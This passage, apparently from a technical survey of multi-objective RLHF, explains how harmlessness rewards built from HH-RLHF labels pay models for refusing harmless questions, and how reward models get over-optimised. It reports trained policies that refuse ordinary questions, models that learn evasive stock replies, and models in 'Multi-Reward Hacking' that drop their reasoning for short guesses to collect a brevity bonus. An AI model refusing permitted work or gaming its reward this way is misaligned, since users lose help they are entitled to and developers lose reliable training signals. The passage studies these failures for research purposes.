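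Their proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network. In a practical test, they trained four language models with 13 reward models each and asked which of two accuracy measures better predicted the true improvement, which they measured with a separate reward model. Ignoring errors on responses with below-average rewards usually improved the prediction. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so neither measure is reliable for choosing a reward model.

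In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints on each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, equivalent to an equally weighted sum, and the other gave a point only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward allowed it to learn both. The half-point model's scores alone would make the constraints seem to conflict, although both rewards were accurate and one model could satisfy both constraints. With some other pairs of constraints, the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

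## Harmlessness rewards that pay for refusing harmless questions

The previous section used an invented example of a harmlessness reward that favors refusals. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset whose initials HH stand for "helpful and harmless", shows how such a reward arises in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the dataset was built at the AI company Anthropic.

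### How the labels favoured evasive replies

Bai and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any task involving text, saw two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as using toxic language or helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The conversation then continued from that response. Over several rounds, the crowdworkers compared about 118,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

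Anthropic's researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On a sample of about 320 pairs, the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Bai and colleagues thought that an evasive reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on the provocative prompts under this procedure. Giving that reply only requires recognising a harmful request, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The researchers would have preferred a model that explains what is wrong with a request and perhaps talks the user out of it. But the conversations always continued from the worse response, so after the first turn the data contained no examples of how to handle a harmful request well.

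Some of the researchers' early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. These policies' harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which changes the balance between the two objectives but doesn't correct the harmlessness labels.

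Another of their experiments suggests why the two kinds of label are hard to use separately. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other kind, while large models trained on a mixture did well on both. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggested that a reward model trained on both kinds may first identify the kind of request and then score the response accordingly.

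A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data has little opportunity to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because nearly every conversation in that data is an attempt to cause harm. Yet methods that draw a Pareto front need a separate score for each objective, and they usually apply both scores to every prompt.

### The yogurt question

Lee and colleagues trained policies, starting from Llama 2-7B, on a pair of rewards of this kind. The rewards came from two GPT-2 large networks, one fitted to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and the other to the helpfulness part. They compared their method, MAESTRO, with several others at eleven settings of the preference weights, then scored the same responses with held-out reward models.

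At settings that favoured harmlessness, the policies refused harmless questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward used in training scored these refusals positively, but the held-out harmlessness scorer scored them negatively. On HH-RLHF, in the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front, held-out scores worsened on both axes as the weight on harmlessness increased. If those scores are right, the extra weight improved neither objective, and more balanced policies dominate those at the harmlessness end, although all of them looked like reasonable compromises on the proxy front.

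The new scores changed the shape of the methods' fronts more than their ranking. MAESTRO stayed ahead and Rewards-in-Context fell back on both the HH-RLHF and BeaverTails datasets. The faulty harmlessness reward affected every method, so comparisons between them could be correct even though half of each front was misleading. A stable ranking is therefore little evidence that the trade-off on the chart is real.

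The held-out harmlessness scorer may also be flawed. Refusing to discuss yogurt harms nobody, so an accurate harmlessness score would rate the refusal and a good answer equally. A scorer that rates the refusal lower probably also measures helpfulness to some extent, like the mixed proxies in the previous section, and this could exaggerate the loss on the harmlessness axis. But even with an accurate scorer, a policy that answers such questions would dominate one that refuses them, because it is more helpful and no more harmful.

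Lee and colleagues also measured how strongly the two training rewards conflict, using responses from a model not yet trained on either. On HH-RLHF, the two reward models ranked 26.0% of response pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated scores, and the rank correlation was −0.652. They concluded that improving one objective usually worsens the other. The figures show this for the scores, but the objectives themselves may conflict much less, because a harmlessness score that rises with every refusal will conflict with a helpfulness score on harmless questions as well as dangerous ones.

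### A trade-off that comes only from the proxies

Suppose, for example, that half of all prompts are harmless and half are harmful. The helpfulness proxy gives a reward of 1 for any answer, and the harmlessness proxy gives a reward of 1 for any refusal. True helpfulness is the share of harmless prompts that the policy answers. The policy does harm only when it answers a harmful prompt, and true harmlessness is the share of all prompts on which it does no harm.

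| Policy | Proxy helpfulness, harmlessness | True helpfulness, harmlessness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers everything | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| Refuses everything | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Refuses only harmful prompts | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Answers only harmful prompts | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |

The policy that refuses only harmful prompts is perfect on both true objectives and dominates the other three policies, so the true front is a single point. On the proxy chart, it appears as a compromise halfway between answering everything and refusing everything. The reverse policy, which refuses every harmless prompt and answers every harmful one, has the same proxy scores.

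If the policy answers a share $a$ of the harmless prompts and a share $b$ of the harmful ones, the scores are

$$\text{proxy: } \left(\tfrac{a+b}{2},\; 1-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right), \qquad \text{true: } \left(a,\; 1-\tfrac{b}{2}\right).$$

The two proxy scores always add up to one, so every policy lies on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and none dominates any other. Because the proxies depend only on how often the policy refuses, no choice of preference weights can single out the perfect policy. Refusing everything scores best when harmlessness has more than half the weight, answering everything scores best when it has less than half, and all policies tie when it has exactly half.

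A KL penalty softens this result because the policy keeps some of the starting model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose the starting model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, which gives true scores of (0.95, 0.95). With $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 0.6 on harmlessness, the exact solution refuses 98.5% of harmful prompts but also 28% of harmless ones, so its true scores are about (0.72, 0.99). At a weight of 0.7, it refuses 74% of harmless prompts and scores about (0.26, 1.00). Most of the extra refusals fall on harmless prompts because the starting model already refused nearly all the harmful ones.

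In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a safety reward alone, and the resulting policy refused most prompts. On the HH-RLHF test prompts, this training lowered the model's average helpfulness score from 5.75 to −2.53 and raised its harmlessness score from 5.25 to 13.07. No other policy in their comparison scored higher on harmlessness, so this one would count as Pareto optimal on these scores.

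Averaging the scores doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. On the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the policy that refused most prompts averaged 2.92 across the two objectives, compared with 2.06 for the model before this training.

The solution in the worked example is to apply each reward only where it is relevant. If the helpfulness reward counted only on harmless prompts and the harmlessness reward only on harmful ones, the perfect policy would win at any positive weights. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue more generally that a system has to work out which objectives apply in a given context before it trades them off. They distinguish this from estimating each objective accurately, and treat refusal as one possible action alongside answering, asking for clarification or admitting uncertainty. Their argument is conceptual, and applying it requires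 recognising the context, which a system can get wrong.

### When refusing is right

The same harmlessness reward can work well on other prompts. Lee and colleagues note that the problem does not arise on BeaverTails because its prompts are harmful, so refusal is the correct response. They therefore regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test of how the methods perform under held-out scorers.

This is broadly right, although the dataset isn't free of harmless questions. The earlier question about hunting animals for fun came from BeaverTails.

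The two rewards conflicted almost equally on both datasets. On BeaverTails, the reward models agreed on 26.1% of pairs, with a rank correlation of −0.657. Strong disagreement between scores therefore can't show whether refusals are justified; that requires looking at the prompts.

On harmful prompts, the helpfulness reward may be the misspecified one. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model repeatedly rewrote its replies to provocative prompts to remove harmful content. With each rewrite, the replies scored higher on harmlessness but lower with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. If the designers don't want their model to help with a bank robbery, a lower score for withdrawing that help is an error too. Part of the conflict between the two objectives on a dataset of harmful prompts could therefore come from a helpfulness reward model that rewards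 compliance.

However, some of the conflict is real. A policy can reach the perfect point in the worked example only if it can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones, and the prompt may not contain enough information to do that when the question is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and dangerous applications. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a request for the electrical details needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The person asking might be preparing a fireworks display or building a bomb.

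Suppose 40% of prompts are harmless, 40% are harmful, and 20% are dual-use, with half of the dual-use prompts coming from legitimate users and half from malicious ones. Helpfulness is now the share of legitimate users who get what they need. A policy that handles the clear cases correctly and refuses all dual-use questions scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 1.0 on harmlessness, or (0.8, 1.0). If it answers them all, it scores (1.0, 0.9). The two objectives now conflict, but only between these two points. The proxies from the earlier example would still produce a front running from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

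A partial answer can improve on both policies' compromises. Suppose a general answer to a dual-use question gives legitimate users half of what they need, but gives malicious users only a tenth of the help they would get from a full answer. A policy that always gives such answers scores (0.9, 0.99), while one that fully answers a random half of the dual-use questions scores (0.9, 0.95). How much helpfulness and harmlessness really conflict therefore depends on which kinds of response the policy can give. Rewards that distinguish only between answering and refusing do not account for the useful options in between.

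### Replies that engage with the request

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues aimed to train a harmless assistant that is never evasive and explains its objections when it declines harmful requests. They attributed the evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier models to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive responses.

Constitutional AI replaces human harmlessness labels with judgements by a language model. A model trained only to be helpful first responds to a provocative prompt. Researchers then instruct it to criticise its response according to a written principle and rewrite it. In one example, the model first recommends an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, then rewrites its reply to say that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten replies.

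In the next stage, this model produced pairs of responses, and another language model chose the less harmful one using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these judgements and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting models were "virtually never evasive", according to the paper.

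The researchers also changed the evaluation so that crowdworkers had to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Under this rule, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on the older human labels declined late in training. The researchers suspected that the model was becoming more evasive. On a separate score for absolute harmfulness, which did not include the new rule, the same kind of model became less harmful as training went on. The apparent effect of harmlessness training thus depended on whether the measure counted an evasive reply as a success.

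The new instructions also narrowed the harmlessness gap between the model trained only for helpfulness and the one trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers thought that penalising evasiveness had raised the helpfulness-only model's ratings and lowered the other model's. They had also switched to a different crowdworker supplier, so the instructions may not fully explain the smaller gap.

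The Constitutional AI models were less harmful than the older models at a given level of helpfulness. This supports the view that part of the earlier trade-off came from the labels. But the comparison is biased in favour of the new models, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the quality that the new method was meant to produce.

The new reward had its own spurious features. With too much training, the models became overly harsh towards users, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses and limited how confident certain AI judgements could be. Both changes seemed to help, but the need for them shows that a written principle can be as open to over-optimisation as a human label.

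### Paying for help within safety limits

OpenAI took the idea of a partial answer further with safe-completions, a method it used to train GPT-5. Its earlier reasoning model o3 had learned to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending largely on the user's apparent intent. In the pyrotechnics example, o3 gave full details when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused to give the same information when slightly different wording made the request sound more suspicious.

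Under the new method, Yuan and colleagues score the response itself. A safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance. A helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1, is high if the response does what the user asked or offers useful alternatives and a well-explained refusal. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

This reward is zero for any severely unsafe response and low for any useless refusal, no matter how well the response scores on the other objective. The invented scores below compare it with a weighted sum that gives safety a weight of 0.9.

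| Prompt and response | $h$, $s$ | Product | Weighted sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless question, full answer | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless question, bare refusal | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use question, full answer | 1, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Dual-use question, general answer | 0.6, 1 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Dual-use question, bare refusal | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Both rewards rank the responses sensibly here because the safety score gives a safe answer the maximum score, but the product separates the responses much more. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the product increases the ratio of the probability of a full answer to the harmless question to that of a refusal by a factor of about 22,000 over the starting model, while the weighted sum increases it by a factor of only 2.7.

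Multiplying helpfulness by safety doesn't correct a faulty safety score. If the scorer wrongly gave a good answer about yogurt 0.2 for safety, the answer would receive a reward of only 0.2, even with a helpfulness score of 1. A polite refusal scoring 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would receive 0.5, so training would favour the refusal. The more basic fix is to give every harmless response full marks for safety. OpenAI also revised its policy on illicit behaviour to focus on whether a response would make harm materially easier, rather than mainly on what the user requested.

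Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Share of responses rated safe | Share judged more helpful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
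| Controlled test, safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons in each pair were ties. In both tests, the model with safe-completion training did at least as well on safety and clearly better on helpfulness. This suggests that refusal training had left the models short of the real front, so one objective could improve without worsening the other. The controlled test is the stronger evidence because its models differed only in their safety training.

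An automatic grader gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled test, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers judged that the additional failures were probably less severe. GPT-5 Thinking produced safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

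### Measuring over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, researchers need harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. They also need truly harmful prompts as a check, since a model that answers everything never over-refuses. They need a separate refusal rate for each set because very different policies can have the same overall rate. In the worked example, the perfect policy refuses only the harmful prompts and its reverse refuses only the harmless ones, yet both refuse half of all prompts.

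Yuan and colleagues included benign prompts in a set of 620 questions related to biological risks to measure over-refusal. In the controlled test, safe-completions raised helpfulness by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 4, with no loss of safety. This result combines benign and dangerous prompts, so it doesn't show how many more harmless questions the model answered. The scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to a response that offers only safety education or general guidance, so a model can raise its average by explaining its refusals better, without answering more questions.

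The results for ChatGPT prompts are more informative because they are separated by the user's apparent intent. In the controlled test, helpfulness rose by more than a full point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. These averages include only responses that the grader considered safe. The results are good evidence that the method replaced bare refusals with more useful ones, but weaker evidence that it reduced over-refusal. Models released after the 2025 ones tested may behave differently.

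Other researchers have tried to improve refusals without changing which questions a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This can make a justified refusal more useful. But a model that wrongly refuses the yogurt question would still refuse it, perhaps now explaining why and suggesting something else to ask.

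## Dialogue rewards that stop being useful past a threshold

A reward that guides training well at low scores can become a bad guide once training pushes its score high enough. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for the point where this happens when a policy trains on two rewards together. They say theirs is, to their knowledge, the first study of over-optimisation in combined reward models. To prevent over-optimisation, they give each reward a target and stop pushing its score up once the policy reaches that target.

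### Two rewards for the next line of a conversation

The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It read part of a transcribed human conversation from the DailyDialog dataset and wrote the next line. The training set had about 35,000 such lines.

Both rewards compared the model's line with what the person in the transcript said. The first was METEOR, a formula that gives credit for matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The second was an intent score. A classifier sorted each line into a category such as informing, asking or directing, and the model received 1 if its line fell in the same category as the original and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant question therefore received an intent score of 1 whenever the original line was also a question.

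Human ratings of every policy would have cost too much, so the researchers built an evaluation score from six other automatic measures:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3}{3} + \frac{x_4+x_5+x_6}{3}\right).$$

The first three measure overlap with the original line, and the other three measure how varied the output is, partly through its maximum length. Each runs from 0 to 1. The researchers chose this score so that pushing either reward too far would lower it, "not to directly model human preferences".

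### Finding the proxy points

A proxy point is the reward value beyond which further increases lower evaluated quality. Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies on METEOR alone and on intent alone to find each reward's proxy point, using five random seeds and no KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.

These single-reward thresholds can be wrong once the rewards are combined. Training on one reward usually moves the other as well, so the evaluation score reflects both changes. Suppose, for example, that $x$ and $y$ are the gains in two rewards since the start of training, and that quality is

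$$Q = -(x-6)^2 - (y-6)^2.$$

The best policy has a gain of 6 on each reward. If training on $x$ leaves $y$ at zero, quality peaks at $x = 6$, and the single run gives the right threshold. But if $y$ rises by half a point for every point of $x$, quality peaks at $x = 7.2$, because until then the benefit from raising $y$ outweighs the harm from pushing $x$ past 6. A run on $y$ would also give 7.2, and a developer who used both thresholds would overshoot on both rewards. If $y$ instead fell by half a point for every point of $x$, quality would peak at $x = 2.4$, which is far too low a threshold.

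The researchers therefore plotted the evaluation score against both rewards, fitted a smooth surface to the data from all the runs, and took its highest point as the joint proxy point. This point differed from the two they had found separately. In their main experiments, the targets were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

The surface is a fairly rough estimate. It is a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, with up to 66 coefficients, and no individual run reached its predicted peak. The researchers hid the parts with little data, a step they call purely heuristic. They also didn't vary the correlation between the rewards, so the experiment shows that the joint point differs from the separate ones, but not that correlation is the reason. The difference could also arise if the best value of one reward depends on the level of the other.

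### From rewards to constraints

With fixed weights, training keeps optimizing both rewards for as long as it runs. Stopping early is a poor solution because one reward may pass its proxy point while the other is still well below its own. The best weights also depend on how long training lasts.

The version that worked best, called ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward at its target. Let $v_{\text{int}}(\pi)$ and $v_{\text{met}}(\pi)$ be the policy's average rewards, and let $v_{\text{KL}}(\pi)$ be the negative of its KL divergence from the starting model. The Lagrangian combines the goal and the two constraints in one expression:

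$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi}\; v_{\text{KL}}(\pi) + \xi_{\text{int}}\big(v_{\text{int}}(\pi) - 0.48\big) + \xi_{\text{met}}\big(v_{\text{met}}(\pi) - 0.23\big).$$

The Lagrange multipliers $\xi_{\text{int}}$ and $\xi_{\text{met}}$ act as preference weights that change throughout training. The algorithm alternates between updating the policy to raise the expression and updating the multipliers to lower it. If the intent score is below 0.48, its bracket is negative, so the algorithm lowers the expression by raising $\xi_{\text{int}}$, which puts more weight on intent. If the score is above 0.48, the algorithm reduces $\xi_{\text{int}}$.

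In the simplest version, each update multiplies the shortfall from the target by a step size and adds the result to the multiplier. The table shows how the intent multiplier changes over a series of invented scores, using a step size of 5.

| Update | Average intent score | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.44 | +0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.47 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
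| 4 | 0.51 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.54 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| 7 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 8 | 0.47 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

The multiplier starts to fall as soon as the score passes its target, but it turns negative only at the sixth update, once the excess has outweighed the earlier shortfall. From then on, training lowers the intent score. At the eighth update the score is below its target again, but the multiplier is still negative, so the score may well fall further before it recovers.

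To limit such swings, Moskovitz and colleagues passed each multiplier through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. They also reduced the weight on staying close to the starting model when the multipliers were high. Training therefore prioritizes the rewards while the policy is far below its targets, then moves it back towards the starting model once it has reached them.

A related version, μ-PPO, requires each reward to be at least as high as its target. Its weights never become negative, so it can stop rewarding a score but can't push that score back down. If training on METEOR also raises the intent score, the intent score can still exceed its proxy point.

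### Results

The researchers compared five methods over runs of 128,000 training steps.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximises a fixed weighted sum with a KL penalty | Lower score than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| PPO-SAT | Penalises squared distance from the targets, with fixed weights | Lower score than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | Maximises the weighted sum but keeps each reward below its target | Lower score than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, unstable training |
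| μ-PPO | Stays close to the starting model with each reward at or above its target | Second-highest final score, intent above its target |
| ξ-PPO | Stays close to the starting model with each reward at its target | Highest final score by a small margin |

The comparison was reasonably fair to ordinary PPO. Finding the proxy points took ten preliminary runs, so the researchers also gave PPO ten runs to find its best weights, which were 1.0 for intent and 0.5 for METEOR. The paper reports its results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. Evaluation scores in the main comparison range from about 0.58 to 0.70, so the advantage of the constrained methods is modest. When the researchers trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable.

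Changing the targets supported the idea of a proxy point. With targets 10% lower, at about 0.43 for intent and 0.21 for METEOR, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. With targets 10% higher, at about 0.53 and 0.25, training raised the rewards too far at the expense of the KL term, and the final score was again lower. The joint proxy points also worked better than those from single-reward runs.

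Ten preliminary runs and a final one take about 1.4 million training steps. To use fewer, Moskovitz and colleagues tried finding the targets with a Nelder–Mead search during a single run of 256,000 steps. The search starts with three pairs of targets, which form a triangle when plotted. For each pair, ξ-PPO trains the policy towards the targets and the researchers measure the evaluation score. The search then replaces the worst pair, usually by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two. For example, if (0.40, 0.15) is worse than (0.44, 0.15) and (0.42, 0.19), the next candidate is (0.46, 0.19). Depending on the result, the triangle expands, contracts or shrinks.

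This run took about 20 hours on one A100 graphics processor, while each ordinary run took 8 to 10, and it achieved a strong evaluation score. One search stopped at a local peak of the fitted surface, while others found the highest peak. The starting triangle mattered a great deal because random targets were often impossible to reach, so the researchers placed it near the starting model's scores. They caution that the range of reachable targets was so small that the first triangle might already have contained a decent pair of targets.

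### A bounded region on the front

On a chart of intent against METEOR, the two thresholds meet at (0.48, 0.23). A policy at (0.50, 0.24) would dominate one at that point and raise the hypervolume, measured from zero, by about 9%, from 0.110 to 0.120. But its quality is lower on the fitted surface.

The policies trained on a single reward correspond to the two ends of an ordinary Pareto front. Without a KL penalty, both kept gaining reward after their evaluated quality had peaked, so the ends of that front would be misleading. The front might also suggest a conflict between the rewards that matters little in practice. ξ-PPO came close to both targets at once, so a developer would not need to sacrifice one reward to bring the other to its useful limit.

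The box is a simplification, because quality on the fitted surface forms a hill, and a policy slightly past one threshold can still be better than one far below both. The thresholds also depend on each other, as the joint proxy point shows.

Targets can select policies that an ordinary weighted sum cannot. In the earlier example of mixed proxies, the policy with true scores of (1, 0) has proxy scores of (0.8, 0.3). Only a negative weight on the second proxy selects it, and constraints that hold each reward at its target allow such a weight. A developer would still need some information about the true rewards to choose those targets.

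A well-chosen target can also limit the damage from a crude proxy. In the previous section's example, the proxies measured only how often a policy refused, and training with a weight of 0.6 on harmlessness led to true scores of about (0.72, 0.99). Suppose the developer instead requires the policy to refuse exactly half of all prompts, the correct share here, while staying as close as possible to the starting model. The exact solution refuses 93% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones, for true scores of about (0.93, 0.96).

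### What the method assumes

Locating the thresholds requires a trusted evaluation score. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of every method they tested, and suggest pausing training occasionally to have human evaluators or another AI model assess the responses. This is much cheaper than paying people to rate every response, but errors in the evaluation carry over to the thresholds.

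Their evaluation score is open to question. A sixth of it is maximum output length, which is a common spurious feature. Half of it measures overlap with the original line, much as METEOR does, so the score isn't a fully independent check on the METEOR reward. The experiments therefore show that constraints can stop training near the peak of a chosen score, but provide little evidence that people would prefer the resulting conversations.

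The sample replies published with the preprint of the same paper are poor for every method. In one conversation, a speaker is upset about being rejected by a university. The other person in the transcript says they are sorry to hear it, but the PPO policy asks "What were you trying to hide" and the ξ-PPO policy asks "What did you do?" In another, a patient describes a sore throat and a headache. ξ-PPO sensibly asks about a fever, while PPO remarks that the patient is always busy. There are too few samples to rank the methods, but they show that a small model can score well in evaluation and still converse badly.

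Constrained training can also be unstable. The mathematical guarantee for this kind of algorithm covers the average of the policies and multipliers over training, under conditions that a neural network doesn't meet. The final policy may be far from that average. In an example run of All-PPO, both multipliers swung repeatedly between positive and negative values, and the rewards swung with them. A Lagrangian method also failed in the experiments with brevity rewards described in the next section. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with an algorithm intended to make the final policy converge. The algorithm still optimizes learned rewards, so it could converge even if those rewards or their thresholds were wrong.

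### Tests with learned reward models

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO on a larger model and on rewards learned from preference data. They trained Alpaca-7B with reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and measured quality with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. To set the threshold, they ran ordinary PPO several times and chose the most conservative of the resulting proxy points.

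The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, as designed, but the gold reward continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to define a threshold for over-optimisation. They also found that training was unstable and that response length varied unpredictably.

If a proxy adds points for padding, a concise answer with a quality of 0.7 can score the same as a much worse padded one. A padded answer with a quality of 0.3 and a bonus of 0.4 also scores 0.7. Both answers satisfy a constraint at 0.7, so quality can fall while the proxy reward stays on target. The KL term favours whichever answer the starting model gives more often, which may not be the better one.

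The test has its own limits. It used a single reward, so it provides no evidence about correlated rewards or the joint proxy points that worked best in the original study. Dai and colleagues also replaced the function that bounds the multiplier with a simple cut-off at −1 and 1, because their runs had relatively few updates. And they were comparing ξ-PPO with their own method.

Their method is based on a different account of where a reward stops being useful. They trained each reward model both to score responses and to predict the text in its training data. They classed a response as unsupported if it contained a word or word fragment that was extremely unlikely in that data. In one PPO run, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses, but on only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported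 responses grew during training. Their method penalises the unlikely words directly, and achieved the highest gold reward in the main comparison with all three reward models.

On this account, the point where a reward stops being useful depends on the kind of response as well as its score. Two policies at the same point on a proxy front could differ greatly in quality if one reached its score with text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

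In another experiment, Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o in place of human judges. Ordinary PPO beat the starting model in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 training steps but in only 46.8% after 158, although the proxy reward kept rising. Their own method improved from 57.5% to 61.5% over the same period. The decline for PPO is small, but it fits the idea that a learned reward has a proxy point. They did not include ξ-PPO in this experiment, so its results with learned rewards are based only on the gold model.

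*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also warns that quality may begin to fall before the proxy reward stops improving. Developers who wait for the proxy to level off may therefore stop training too late, so they need separate evidence about quality to decide when to stop.

Many constrained methods set their thresholds without such evidence. For example, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) requires the policy to close 70% of the helpfulness gap between the starting policy and a greedy one, with both ends of the gap estimated by the learned reward model. A minimum of this kind can stop training from sacrificing helpfulness for another objective, but it can't locate a proxy point, because the reward model would have to detect its own errors. The paper acknowledges this limit, describing one of its plots as "not independent evidence that the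 reward model is accurate".

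## Correct answers combined with a bonus for short ones

Two rewards can each measure exactly what their designers asked for and still mislead a model when added together. A program can check a final answer against the known solution with few mistakes and count tokens (words or fragments of words) with none. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the average of two rewards like these. Many of the models stopped solving problems and gave short guesses instead.

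### What the models learned

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models on hard mathematics problems. The correctness reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the Qwen models in the main experiments, the brevity reward was 1 for any response under 200 tokens, right or wrong. The researchers also designed a gated reward, which gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct.

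The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on held-out problems. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, and the last three columns give shares of single attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Mean tokens | Correct | Short | Correct and short |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.118 |
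| Average of the two | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 | 1.000 | 0.207 |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.438 | 0.705 | 0.332 |

One test problem asks for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, trained on correctness alone, works through the arithmetic in 205 tokens and correctly answers 4. After training on the average, it gives only a final answer of 1, in 8 tokens.

A developer who compared the averaged run only with the starting model would see both rewards improve. Comparing it with the run trained on correctness alone shows the failure. The starting model's score is so low partly because responses were capped at 512 tokens. Its responses averaged 497 tokens, so it probably ran out of space on many problems.

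The damage varied a lot between models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a bonus for answers under 512 tokens, reached an accuracy of 0.708 when trained on correctness alone, 0.579 with the average and 0.663 with the gate. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the average kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 because it learned to reason within the 128 tokens its bonus allowed. Its accuracy was 0.627 with the gate and 0.766 with correctness alone.

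In a programming task, programs earned the bonus by running in under 60 milliseconds. Averaging the bonus with the correctness reward lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, as the model wrote fast programs that failed the tests. With the gated reward, pass@4 was 0.595.

The largest drops came from two bonuses that no designer would want. One rewarded negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have one, and the other rewarded programs that exit within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. Averaging with these bonuses reduced Qwen3-4B's pass@4 to 0.041 and 0.108, respectively. These runs show that an easy bonus can pull a model far from its task, but only the brevity and speed bonuses support the claim that sensible rewards can fail when combined.

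### A model with two strategies

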